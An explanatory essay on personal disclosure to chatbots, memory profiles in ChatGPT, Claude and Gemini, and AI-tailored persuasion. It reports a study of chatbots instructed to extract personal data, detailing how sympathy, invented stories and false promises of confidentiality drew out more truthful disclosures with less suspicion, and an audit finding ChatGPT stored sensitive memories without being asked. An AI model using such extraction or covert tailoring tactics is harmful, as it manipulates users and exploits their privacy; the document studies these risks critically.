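# Personal Disclosures to Chatbots and Tailored Persuasion by AI

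## What the question is and how persuasion is measured

Tailored persuasion means fitting an argument, offer or advice to what the persuader knows about a particular person. Salespeople, doctors and canvassers do it, and the idea goes back at least to Aristotle. Until recently, only humans could do it well. Chatbots are programs that hold conversations using a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to write more of it. They have changed tailored persuasion because they can write a new message for each reader at almost no cost, and because people volunteer facts to them that a persuader would want, such as their symptoms, debts, quarrels and political doubts. Psychologists call this self-disclosure. The question is how much more persuasive a chatbot is with those facts than without them.

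In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave accounting and retrain as a teacher, and adds that she is afraid of failing at something new. Three weeks later, she asks it for help with a spreadsheet formula. The chatbot answers correctly, then suggests a paid spreadsheet course with a personal tutor and a refund if things don't work out. The suggestion emphasizes safety when it could have emphasized price or speed, and nothing on her screen connects that choice to the earlier conversation.

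A milder version involves no product. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), the AI scientist Josh Joseph imagines a user who mentions money worries in passing. Weeks later, the chatbot's career advice leans towards better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the user better, and the user cannot see why. Advertising adds a party with a stake in the answer. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of advertisements inside chatbot replies, describes a user who asks for general travel tips and gets a detailed itinerary that relies on booking through Expedia, and who may never learn of other options.

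### From disclosure to effect

The spreadsheet case has four steps:

1. Disclosure. The woman tells the chatbot that she fears failure.
2. Inference and storage. The system keeps her statement, or something it derives from it, such as "prefers low-risk options". She never said that, which makes it an inferred trait.
3. Tailoring. The later reply stresses the tutor and the refund because of what the system has on file.
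4. Effect. She buys the course or she doesn't, and what matters is whether the tailoring made a difference to that.

Each step between disclosure and persuasion can occur without leading to the next. A company may store intimate facts without ever using them to sell anything, or a chatbot may use them in a reply that is no more persuasive. Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the next, and an experiment in which tailoring works with accurate data is weak evidence that it would work with a profile full of outdated guesses. The researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz similarly divide the field into how a system gathers personal information, what type of information it is, what strategy turns it into a message, and how the message reaches the person (Kellogg Insight, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, 2026).

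The source of the information also matters. An operator can supply it in advance, for example by writing into the model's instructions that the user is 44 and votes Labour. The user can mention it in the current chat, which puts it in the context window, the text available to the model as it writes a reply. Or the system can carry it over from earlier chats, which is called "memory". According to OpenAI's documentation, as reported by Quartz (2026), ChatGPT can keep details from earlier chats, uploaded files and connected apps and use them in new conversations.

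Most experiments on tailoring test information supplied in advance, because researchers then know exactly what the model had and can withhold it at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used a survey to collect people's opinions, their reasons and nine demographic and political facts, and gave some or all of this to the model. But participants held a conversation whether or not the model had the survey data, and people can reveal a lot about themselves in a few minutes of arguing. The comparison therefore shows what survey data add to an ordinary chat. It does not show what useful information the model got from the chat itself, or test the effect of memory accumulated over weeks, on which the spreadsheet case depends.

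### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which receives the persuasive message, or a control group, which does not. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a difference in their opinions afterward comes from the message. Comparing people only with their own earlier answers is less reliable, because opinions drift and many people answer the same question differently the second time. Sometimes the control group gets a placebo. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed the control group a car insurance advertisement, while the other groups watched campaign advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race.

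Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in a way that is now common in chatbot studies. Their 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average rating afterwards minus the control group's, in percentage points. The first rating shows who started out opposed, and adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. Asking again later shows whether the change lasts. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to one model remained.

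Opinion is only one of the outcomes a study can measure. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, separate attitudes from intentions and behaviour, and warn that asking people how persuasive they find a message may overstate its real influence. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates that matching political ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Here, a person counts as persuaded if they rate the ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which does not mean that they changed their vote.

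For yes-or-no outcomes such as purchases, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio should be reported with the baseline rate, because the same ratio can mean a small or a large absolute change. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook ads for a beauty retailer in versions for extraverted and introverted women, and inferred the women's personalities from the pages they had liked. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality had 1.54 times the odds of buying compared with women who saw a mismatched ad. About 15 in every 100,000 bought after a matching ad (238 of 1,576,505), compared with about 10 in every 100,000 after a mismatched one (152 of 1,553,488). With a baseline of 40%,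 the same odds ratio would raise purchases to about 51%.

### The tailoring gain

None of these figures isolates the effect of personal information. The tailoring gain does this by taking a system's persuasive effect with personal information and subtracting the same system's effect without it.

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering the centre, and 4,000 residents rate the plan from 0 to 100. All four groups of 1,000 start at an average of 50. (These numbers are invented.)

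| Group | Average afterwards | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no persuasive chat | 51 | – |
| Chatbot without personal information | 58 | 7 points |
| Chatbot with correct personal information | 59 | 8 points |
| Chatbot with another person's information | 55 | 4 points |

The tailoring gain is 8 − 7 = 1 point. A journalist could truthfully report that a personalized chatbot moved opinion by eight points, even though seven of them had nothing to do with personalization. Correct tailoring also beats wrong tailoring (the last row) by four points, so a study with only those two groups would make the effect of personal data look four times as large as it is.

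*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* argues that studies routinely make this mistake, confusing the benefit of a matching message with the harm of a mismatched one. The beauty experiment has this weakness, since every woman in it saw an ad written for one personality or the other. In a further experiment, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored ad for a puzzle game with the company's standard ad, and the odds ratio for installing the game fell to 1.15. The product and audience also differed, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the fairer baseline. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* acknowledges uncertainty about whether matching helped or mismatching hurt in most of its results, although one of its studies included generic messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* has a cleaner design,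 in which one group read messages tailored to their true attributes, one read messages tailored to false attributes, one read the best untargeted message, and a control group read none.

Small gains are also hard to detect. If ratings in the invented city have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups of 1,000 is about 2.2 points, more than double the gain. With groups of 10,000, it would be about 0.7 points. Adjusting for the earlier ratings also reduces the margin, sometimes by a lot. A modest study may therefore miss a real tailoring gain or find a large one by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect a gain of 0.43 points.

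### Careful and superficial processing

The elaboration likelihood model, which still guides much research on persuasion, gives some reason to expect tailoring either to increase persuasion or to reduce it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) wanted to make sense of a literature in which almost every factor raised persuasion in some studies, had no effect in others and lowered it in the rest. Elaboration is their word for how carefully a person thinks about the arguments. People with the motivation and ability to think take the "central route" and respond to the quality of the case. People who are distracted or indifferent take the "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. Most processing falls somewhere between the two. Opinions changed through careful thought tend to last longer and predict behaviour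 better.

*Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an early test in which students read a proposal for a new exam policy. The policy would start either next year, when it would affect them, or in ten years, when it would not. Strong arguments persuaded the affected students more than weak ones did, and the source's credibility made no difference. The other students were influenced only by the source's credibility. A message that fits the reader can work in both situations, but its effect depends on how hard the reader is thinking. Someone who is barely paying attention takes the fit itself as a sign that the message is right. If someone is already thinking hard, the fit can make their thoughts more favourable to the message. In between, it can make people think harder, which helps a strong argument and hurts a weak one. For example, a pitch about safety might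 lead the accountant to read the refund terms, and the tailoring would backfire if those terms were poor.

The model's flexibility is also a problem, because it can explain success, failure and backfire after the fact. It yields a real prediction only when researchers vary the strength of the arguments or how much people think about them.

### The dispute over microtargeting

Microtargeting, using data about people to send them different messages, was controversial well before chatbots. After the 2016 US election, it became widely known that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at voters. Researchers have since argued about whether targeting works better than sending everyone one good message. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) contrasts the fear that microtargeting can swing elections with political scientists' repeated finding that ads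 have small and uniform effects.

Targeting helps only when different people respond best to different messages. If one ad is the best choice for every voter, the campaign should show everyone that ad and has no use for data on individual voters. Coppock and colleagues looked for differences in response in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 presidential campaign ads. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded much alike. The researchers also show that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have been misled by a handful of large effects in opposite directions and looked for reasons for them. However, the ads were about some of the most famous people in the country, and the analysis sorted voters by party and state but did not measure personality.

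An experiment by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues was more favourable to targeting. According to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*), they first tested many video ads for an immigration bill and for universal basic income on over 23,000 people, then used the results to pick ads for about 5,000 participants. Choosing ads by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. Using more attributes, up to four, brought no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies, and it shrank in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. This suggests that knowing a little about a person is useful, but that a detailed profile may not help much more.

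These campaigns chose among finished ads. A language model can write a new argument for each person and then answer their objections, so the old results do not settle what chatbots can do. Researchers still disagree about how much tailoring helps. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) calls the benefits of microtargeting "well-established". *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a split between studies in which tailoring helps and large studies in which it adds little to a strong generic prompt. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* tested both customized messages and conversations meant to provoke careful thought, and did not find that either persuaded people more than a single generic message.

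### Persuasion and manipulation

Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, while Hölbling and colleagues define it as a deliberate attempt to influence. Neither definition rules out manipulation, and there is no agreed test for where persuasion becomes manipulation. Some writers focus on secrecy. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it "arguably a manipulative tactic" to fit messages to someone's personality without their awareness or control. Others focus on the exploitation of weakness. Matz and colleagues give the example of casino ads aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling, and contrast this with using the same technique to guide people with early signs of depression towards help. A commentary from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) raises the concern that a system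 could go further and cultivate loneliness or anger to make people easier to persuade.

The spreadsheet course is hard to classify under these tests. If the tutor is good and the refund is real, the reply gave the accountant true and relevant reasons to buy. But it also used a fear she had mentioned for another purpose, without telling her. An experiment can measure how much the pitch influenced her, but not whether that influence was persuasion or manipulation, and the law has had to make its own distinctions.

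## Why people tell chatbots personal things, and how chatbots draw them out

The accountant mentioned her fear of failure because she wanted advice about retraining, and the advice would have been worse without it. People probably tell chatbots a lot this way, as background to a question. In what researchers call the "privacy calculus", a person discloses something if the expected benefit, such as a better answer, outweighs the expected harm, such as embarrassment.

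People are not very good at this calculation. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people revealed more sensitive and even incriminating information to an unprofessional-looking website that invited them to test how bad they were than to professional-looking sites of well-known institutions. In Spiekermann (2001), most online shoppers said that privacy was important to them, but then answered most of an animated sales assistant's questions, including highly personal ones. Changing the privacy statement made no difference to how much they revealed, and a mention of EU regulation seemed to give them a false sense of security.

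### An audience that does not judge

Some disclosures are factual ("I have two children") and others are emotional ("I'm ashamed of how I treated them"). Emotional disclosure is often more intimate and makes people more hesitant, according to *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025). Their hesitation depends partly on who seems to be listening. Someone typing to a chatbot sees no disapproving reaction and may forget that other people could read the messages. The same paper reviews evidence that anonymity increases disclosure on social media, especially about bad experiences, and that people share more on Instagram Stories partly because the posts disappear. A chatbot conversation can feel just as private and temporary, even if the company stores it.

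If people disclose more when they have no visible audience, giving the chatbot a visual presence might make them more guarded. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes an experiment that fits this idea, in which people in a counselling session disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual interface cue, especially if it had an introverted personality. But Spiekermann's shoppers confided in an animated figure, so a face doesn't stop people from answering.

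### Social habits carried over to computers

A low fear of judgement explains why people hold back less with a machine, but not why they answer questions they could ignore. One theory is that people treat computers as social partners, out of habits they learned with other people. Reeves and Nass (1996) tested this by asking people to rate a computer's performance. The ratings were more favourable when that computer asked for them than when a different computer did, much as people are politer about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments of this kind and called the behaviour mindless, meaning that people apply social rules, and even gender stereotypes, to computers without considering whether they make sense there.

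One such rule is reciprocity. When someone tells us something personal, we feel some pressure to share something equally personal. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), a study of chatbots that make recommendations, reviews research on online forums in which replies tended to match the original posts in how much information, thought and feeling they disclosed, with the strongest match for feelings. This is only a correlation, and people who like to discuss their feelings may choose to reply to emotional posts. The study also cites more direct evidence that a chatbot that disclosed a lot about itself drew deeper thoughts and more feelings from users on sensitive topics than one that disclosed little.

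According to social penetration theory, relationships move from superficial to intimate disclosure as trust grows. A stranger who opens by asking about debts seems rude, but the same question may seem natural after ten minutes of talking about work.

A chatbot has no personal experiences to share in return for a user's, and inventing them can make the user feel less close to it. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 university students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closer to it after a little disclosure than after none or a lot. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose with the depth of disclosure. The ratings measured how students felt about the counsellor, which may not match how much they would have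 told it.

### Moon's experiments with a confiding computer

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) studied how a computer could get consumers to reveal intimate information. Her Experiment 1 tested reciprocity and the sequence of questions. In the reciprocal version, the computer told people something about its own configuration or speed before each question, while people in the comparison condition saw only the questions. Themistocleous and colleagues quote an example in which the computer said it could run at up to 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential because most users never needed such speeds, and then asked what had been the person's biggest disappointment in life.

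People disclosed more when the computer first offered facts about itself that were clearly not secrets, such as its processor speed. They also disclosed more when the questions started easy and became more intimate.

The effect of question order has held up better than the effect of reciprocity. Themistocleous and colleagues asked 1,276 people in the UK 18 questions on topics from shopping to drug use and sexual preferences, using 27 versions of an online questionnaire. People answered 93.9% of the questions when the easiest came first, 91.4% in random order and 89.8% when the most invasive came first. Some earlier researchers had found the opposite, and theorized that a very invasive question makes the rest seem mild.

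In the questionnaire, reciprocity took the form of a statement before each question. The answer rate was 93.3% when the statements explained why the company wanted the information, compared with 92.0% with no statement and 90.9% with unrelated facts, such as how many countries the company operated in. These differences are small, and the reported significance levels are hard to reconcile with them, since a gap of 1.3 points is reported as almost as significant as one of 2.4. Still, unrelated facts clearly didn't help, which seems to conflict with Moon's findings. One possible reason is that the computer in her study talked about itself, on a theme that led into the question, while a fact about a company's operations doesn't sound like a personal disclosure.

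In Experiment 2, Moon also tested whether an intimate exchange with a computer affects consumers' behaviour in later interactions, and found evidence that it can. This is an early direct link between disclosure and influence. In the spreadsheet case, the system's influence comes from what it knows about the accountant. But confiding in a machine might also change how a person responds to it, regardless of what they confided, in which case a chatbot could gain influence even from a disclosure it did not retain.

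An experiment that measures the gain from tailoring could easily miss this. If the groups with and without tailoring have both had a friendly, revealing conversation with the chatbot, any influence from the relationship is present in both and cancels out when they are compared. Moon's participants used a far simpler machine, though, so her result is weak evidence of how large such an effect would be today.

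### A trial of chatbots built to extract information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test with modern chatbots, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, each of which combined one of four sets of instructions with one of three openly available language models. Participants could talk about anything. They knew only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, and the researchers explained the real purpose afterwards.

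The benign chatbots held a conversation. The other three kinds had instructions to collect personal information. The direct chatbots asked for it openly at every turn, and the user-benefit chatbots helped with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal chatbots also helped first, but added sympathy, reassurance, short stories about other people's experiences and a promise of confidentiality. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories. Its counts agreed well with those of a researcher who checked a sample of 60 conversations by hand.

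| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Share of 40 confirmed cases of fake data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | High | 40% |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | Lower than direct and user-benefit | 10% |

According to a King's College London press statement, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. Most of the benign conversations contained almost no personal details, so even a large multiple may not amount to much. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they were more careful with them or because the chatbots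 asked about them less.

Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call reciprocity the "clear winner" because, although it drew out less information, the information was more truthful and the strategy aroused less suspicion. Someone who wants as many details as possible might still prefer the direct chatbot. A persuader has more reason to want accurate information, since an argument tailored to a false profile may persuade less than one that isn't tailored at all.

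The evidence on truthfulness is fairly good. The researchers sampled people who admitted giving fake data and people who said their data was real, then compared what they had told the chatbot with their records on Prolific, the recruitment site. Of the 61 people they could check, 57 had accurately reported whether their data was real. The table's last column is less informative about the benign chatbots, because people who reveal almost nothing have few opportunities to lie.

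### Why the reciprocal chatbots met less resistance

The three kinds of malicious chatbot asked for personal data about equally often, so the difference in people's reactions had more to do with what they asked and how. In one conversation, a participant told a user-benefit chatbot about considering a job change, feeling awkward around colleagues and being badly paid. The chatbot asked what had happened with the colleagues, and then for the participant's name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, and had to repeat the original request to return to the topic. Participants expressed discomfort with the questions in about 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% with user-benefit chatbots. Nobody reported discomfort with a reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic and one asked why it needed the information when it was "just an AI".

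The reciprocal chatbots' questions followed more naturally from what people had already told them. When a participant asked for honeymoon advice, one of these chatbots asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage. This answer would be very useful to a persuader, but a count of personal details may give it no more weight than a name and an age. The count could therefore understate what the reciprocal chatbots obtained.

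The chatbots used every part of the reciprocal strategy at once, so it is hard to know which part mattered. The sympathy may have accounted for most of the effect and the stories for very little, which would fit both the participants' complaints and the experiment by Jang and colleagues. The promise of confidentiality, which would be a lie in a real product built to extract data, may also have mattered.

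Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, and found their questions about as relevant and justified. They thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much and rated the privacy risk as higher, but often answered anyway. Some gave false names or vague answers ("I am from a small city") to protect themselves. Such answers offer limited protection, because a language model can sometimes infer the missing facts from the rest of a conversation.

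The largest of the three models, a version of Meta's Llama, obtained the most information and often asked several questions in a row. The smallest, made by the French company Mistral, tended to stop asking after two or three exchanges and just answer the user's questions. The largest model's users complained more about being asked for too much, but didn't see a greater privacy risk. Today's models follow instructions much better, so a chatbot given the same aims would probably stray from them less often.

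### Conversation compared with a form

Companies could already collect personal information with forms, so Zhan and colleagues tested a form on 50 more people. It offered a more personalized chat in return for optional details such as age, income and religion. Only 12 people (24%) gave any information. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

By comparison, on the largest model, 39 of the 40 people who talked to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal one revealed something personal. The first group answered 84% of the chatbot's personal questions and the second answered 88%. Their answers were also richer than those to the form's open question, which at most drew remarks like "I like country music".

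The comparison is somewhat unfair to the form, which had a button for continuing without giving any data. A conversation has no such button, and a person who wants advice has to describe the problem. But this is a real difference between forms and chatbots, and it probably explains part of the result. Ignoring a chatbot's question can feel rude or make its answer less useful, whereas leaving a form field blank has no downside.

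### What people reveal in ordinary use

Real conversations also contain a lot of personal information. Zhan and colleagues cite a study of ShareGPT52K, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, which found that people often shared sensitive material such as medical records and payslips. A 2024 analysis of another collection, WildChat, found that people also talked about their preferences, health and relationships, which a search for names and addresses would miss. Users also reveal things about friends and relatives, who have had no say in it.

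These collections show what kinds of things people disclose, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the average user does so. People whose chats are in a public collection may differ from those who keep theirs private. Zhan and colleagues add that researchers who use only these collections can't tell how much of the information is false. Both collections also come from general-purpose assistants. People may disclose much more to a companion app, which plays the part of a friend or partner, and little beyond an address to a shop's chatbot when they ask about a late parcel. The details ChatGPT stores in its memory are another source of evidence, though they show only what the system kept.

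Ordinary products fall between the benign and malicious chatbots in the trial. The benign ones seldom asked for personal information and obtained almost none. A commercial assistant may well ask follow-up questions and respond with sympathy, because that makes it more helpful or more pleasant to use. The reciprocal chatbots also used these techniques, but they were instructed to collect data. Participants said they would be about as willing to share the same information with ChatGPT, but people's stated intentions about privacy are a weak guide to what they do.

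The trial also lasted for a single conversation, with paid participants who may have trusted the university behind the study, so it can't show what happens as people build up trust over repeated use. To find out how much ordinary design choices matter, researchers could randomly vary how warm a commercial assistant is and how many follow-up questions it asks, then count what people disclose over several weeks. They would also need to separate what people volunteer from what they reveal only because the chatbot asked. A rule against intrusive questions would not have stopped the accountant from disclosing her fear of failure, because she brought it up herself.

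## How a conversation becomes a stored profile

The language model behind a chatbot does not change during a conversation, so it holds no record of the accountant after she closes her chat about retraining. If a reply in a later chat draws on her fear of failure, another part of the system must have stored some text about it and added that text to the model's input. All the stored text about one person amounts to a profile.

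### From a message to a memory

Whatever the accountant types enters the context window, so the model can take her fear into account until the chat ends, even if the system stores nothing.

The system then has to select what to keep. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of ChatGPT in which the model did this during the chat, using a tool named "bio" to store facts about the user. OpenAI's policy was to keep what would help in later conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks. The model was supposed to leave out trivial, short-lived, overly personal or sensitive details unless the user asked ChatGPT to remember them.

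Next, the model writes a note, often a single sentence in the third person. Loose wording can turn a remark about one decision into an inferred trait. One real entry in the study recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

In a later chat, the system retrieves stored text and adds it to the model's input along with the new question. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the added context is likely to improve the answer. ChatGPT can also use memory in web searches, for instance by adding a user's location or diet to a search for restaurants. If the accountant asks about spreadsheet courses, her profile could influence which courses the model finds and how it describes them.

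### Notes, searches and summaries

Products differ in what they store and when. The simplest design is a list of saved notes, each with one fact or preference. Users can read the list to see roughly what the system has stored about them. But notes go out of date, and the model can't use anything from earlier chats that it didn't save.

A chatbot can also search old conversations. The system finds passages related to the new question and copies them into the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, worked this way in September 2025. The software developer Simon Willison asked it to list its tools and found one for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones. At that time Claude kept no written profile and started each chat without any information from earlier ones. This method preserves the user's own words, and the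 model draws conclusions from them afresh each time. Anything the user has ever typed could be used in a later reply.

The third design is a summary that the system rewrites as new chats come in. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads across many conversations and writes an up-to-date account of the user. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that they went. A summary can also connect things the user never did. If the accountant mentions her fear of failure in one chat, her small savings in another and a sick parent in a third, a summary could describe her as someone who badly needs security.

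The leading products now mix these designs:

| Product | Saved notes | Use of past chats | Summary drawn from many chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, as an older option that some users can switch back to | Yes, when likely to improve a reply | Yes, updated continually |
| Claude | Yes, sorted by topic and written during the chat | Yes, on paid plans | Only for a few organizations still on an older version |
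| Gemini | Yes, if the user enters them or asks Gemini to remember something | Yes | Yes, on a page that began rolling out in November 2026 |

ChatGPT has changed the most. OpenAI added saved notes in April 2024 and the first version of dreaming a year later. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* that OpenAI released a much improved version in June 2026. The company had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, so detailed memory is no longer mainly for paying customers. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may omit details the system can still use.

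Claude's older memory was a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics as the user chats, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. Anthropic had moved most users to this version by the end of August 2026. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to store them, but Claude never saves some facts, such as immigration status, even on request.

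Google's Gemini has long let people save facts by hand, such as "I don't own a car", according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It also learns from past chats. *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*, from The Decoder, reports that this feature is on by default in Europe and stores details including people's names, jobs, hobbies and locations. A new summary page sorts what Gemini has learned into categories. The page is officially for adults in the US who pay for a Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked on a free account outside the US.

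Gemini can also read users' email, photos, searches and YouTube history if they allow it. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026), writing for Google, explains that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini's context window of a million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude. The system therefore picks out and condenses what seems relevant, which Google calls "context packing". If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, Gemini might look up the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and past restaurant reservations. The profile of a user who connects these sources can therefore go far beyond what they have told the chatbot.

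A profile can also move between companies. Google's *Make the switch* offers a prompt that users can paste into a rival chatbot to get a summary of their preferences, which they then paste into Gemini. Claude has a similar feature. Any mistake in the old chatbot's summary may carry over to the new one.

### What ChatGPT kept about 65 people

The companies' pages describe how memory is meant to work, and Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT actually stored. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and the researchers asked 80 ChatGPT users to request theirs and donate it. The users, recruited through Prolific, were mostly from the US and four EU countries and had at least 100 conversations each. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them, about 32 per person. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 messages,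 so even in chats where ChatGPT stored something, it stored only about one entry for every eleven messages.

Users rarely asked ChatGPT to save these entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in 84 cases. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. OpenAI's rules allow this if the information may be useful later, but another of its help pages, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The true share of unrequested entries may be a little lower than 96%, because the trigger words listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages.

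The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the entries contained:

| Content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as EU law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content, such as goals, feelings or beliefs | 52% | 97% |

The right-hand column matters more for an individual. Only about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained special-category data, yet more than half of the people had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not proactively remember sensitive information. Users had requested only 84 of the entries, so even if all of those were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries were stored without a request.

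However, that calculation relies on fairly unreliable labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand. On the two legal categories, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. A figure as low as 7% could therefore be much too high or much too low. The 28% may be too low, since the EU definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which could include nearly everything in a user's chatbot memory.

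The psychological labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement between the model and the researchers, but the category is broad. It includes preferences, wishes and goals, which appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, so a note that someone wants vegetarian recipes could count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. One intimate entry recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another, labelled as a belief, recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors.

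A user's goals would probably be more useful to a persuader than their feelings, because goals last longer. Dash and colleagues contrast this with social media advertising, where knowing that someone belongs to a broad group, such as people interested in running, is often enough. A chatbot that helps the same person over many months has more use for their goals, and an argument for buying or doing something would appeal to those same goals.

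### How faithful the entries were

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written. They measured this by how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which does not establish that the memory is accurate. Many words will appear in a long history by chance. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. The full history also included memories ChatGPT had written earlier, so an old mistake could make a new one look well supported.

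In a better test, GPT-4o rated whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Dash and colleagues checked 50 examples and mostly agreed with the ratings. The weakly supported and unsupported memories would come to about three for the average user who had any stored memories. Some of these were probably correct, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded. For example, it rated a user's name as unsupported, but the name may well have come from an attached CV.

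These results come from a small group of regular users, nearly three quarters of them men, and a system that OpenAI has since replaced for many people. The audit covered individual saved notes, while ChatGPT's current summary draws on whole conversations, including ones that would never have triggered a note. Another experiment gives a rough idea of how this could affect what is stored. The researchers, who were building a tool that rewords questions to reveal less about the user, trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on far more of the messages. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The total amount stored would grow much more than these percentages, since there would be many more entries.

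### Inferring what people did not say

Most of the memories in the audit stayed close to the user's words. But a language model can also infer things a person never mentioned, such as their personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress).

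In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could measure these traits through conversation. Thirty-three people each had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each chat was built around a question that didn't mention personality. One question was whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, and another was about a recent mistake. A separate model read each person's 20 transcripts and scored the five traits. Participants then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire.

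The two sets of scores correlated moderately, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The chat score accounts for about a third of the differences between people in questionnaire extraversion, but only about a seventh for agreeableness. This is enough to beat guessing across a large group, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about one person. With only 33 people, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

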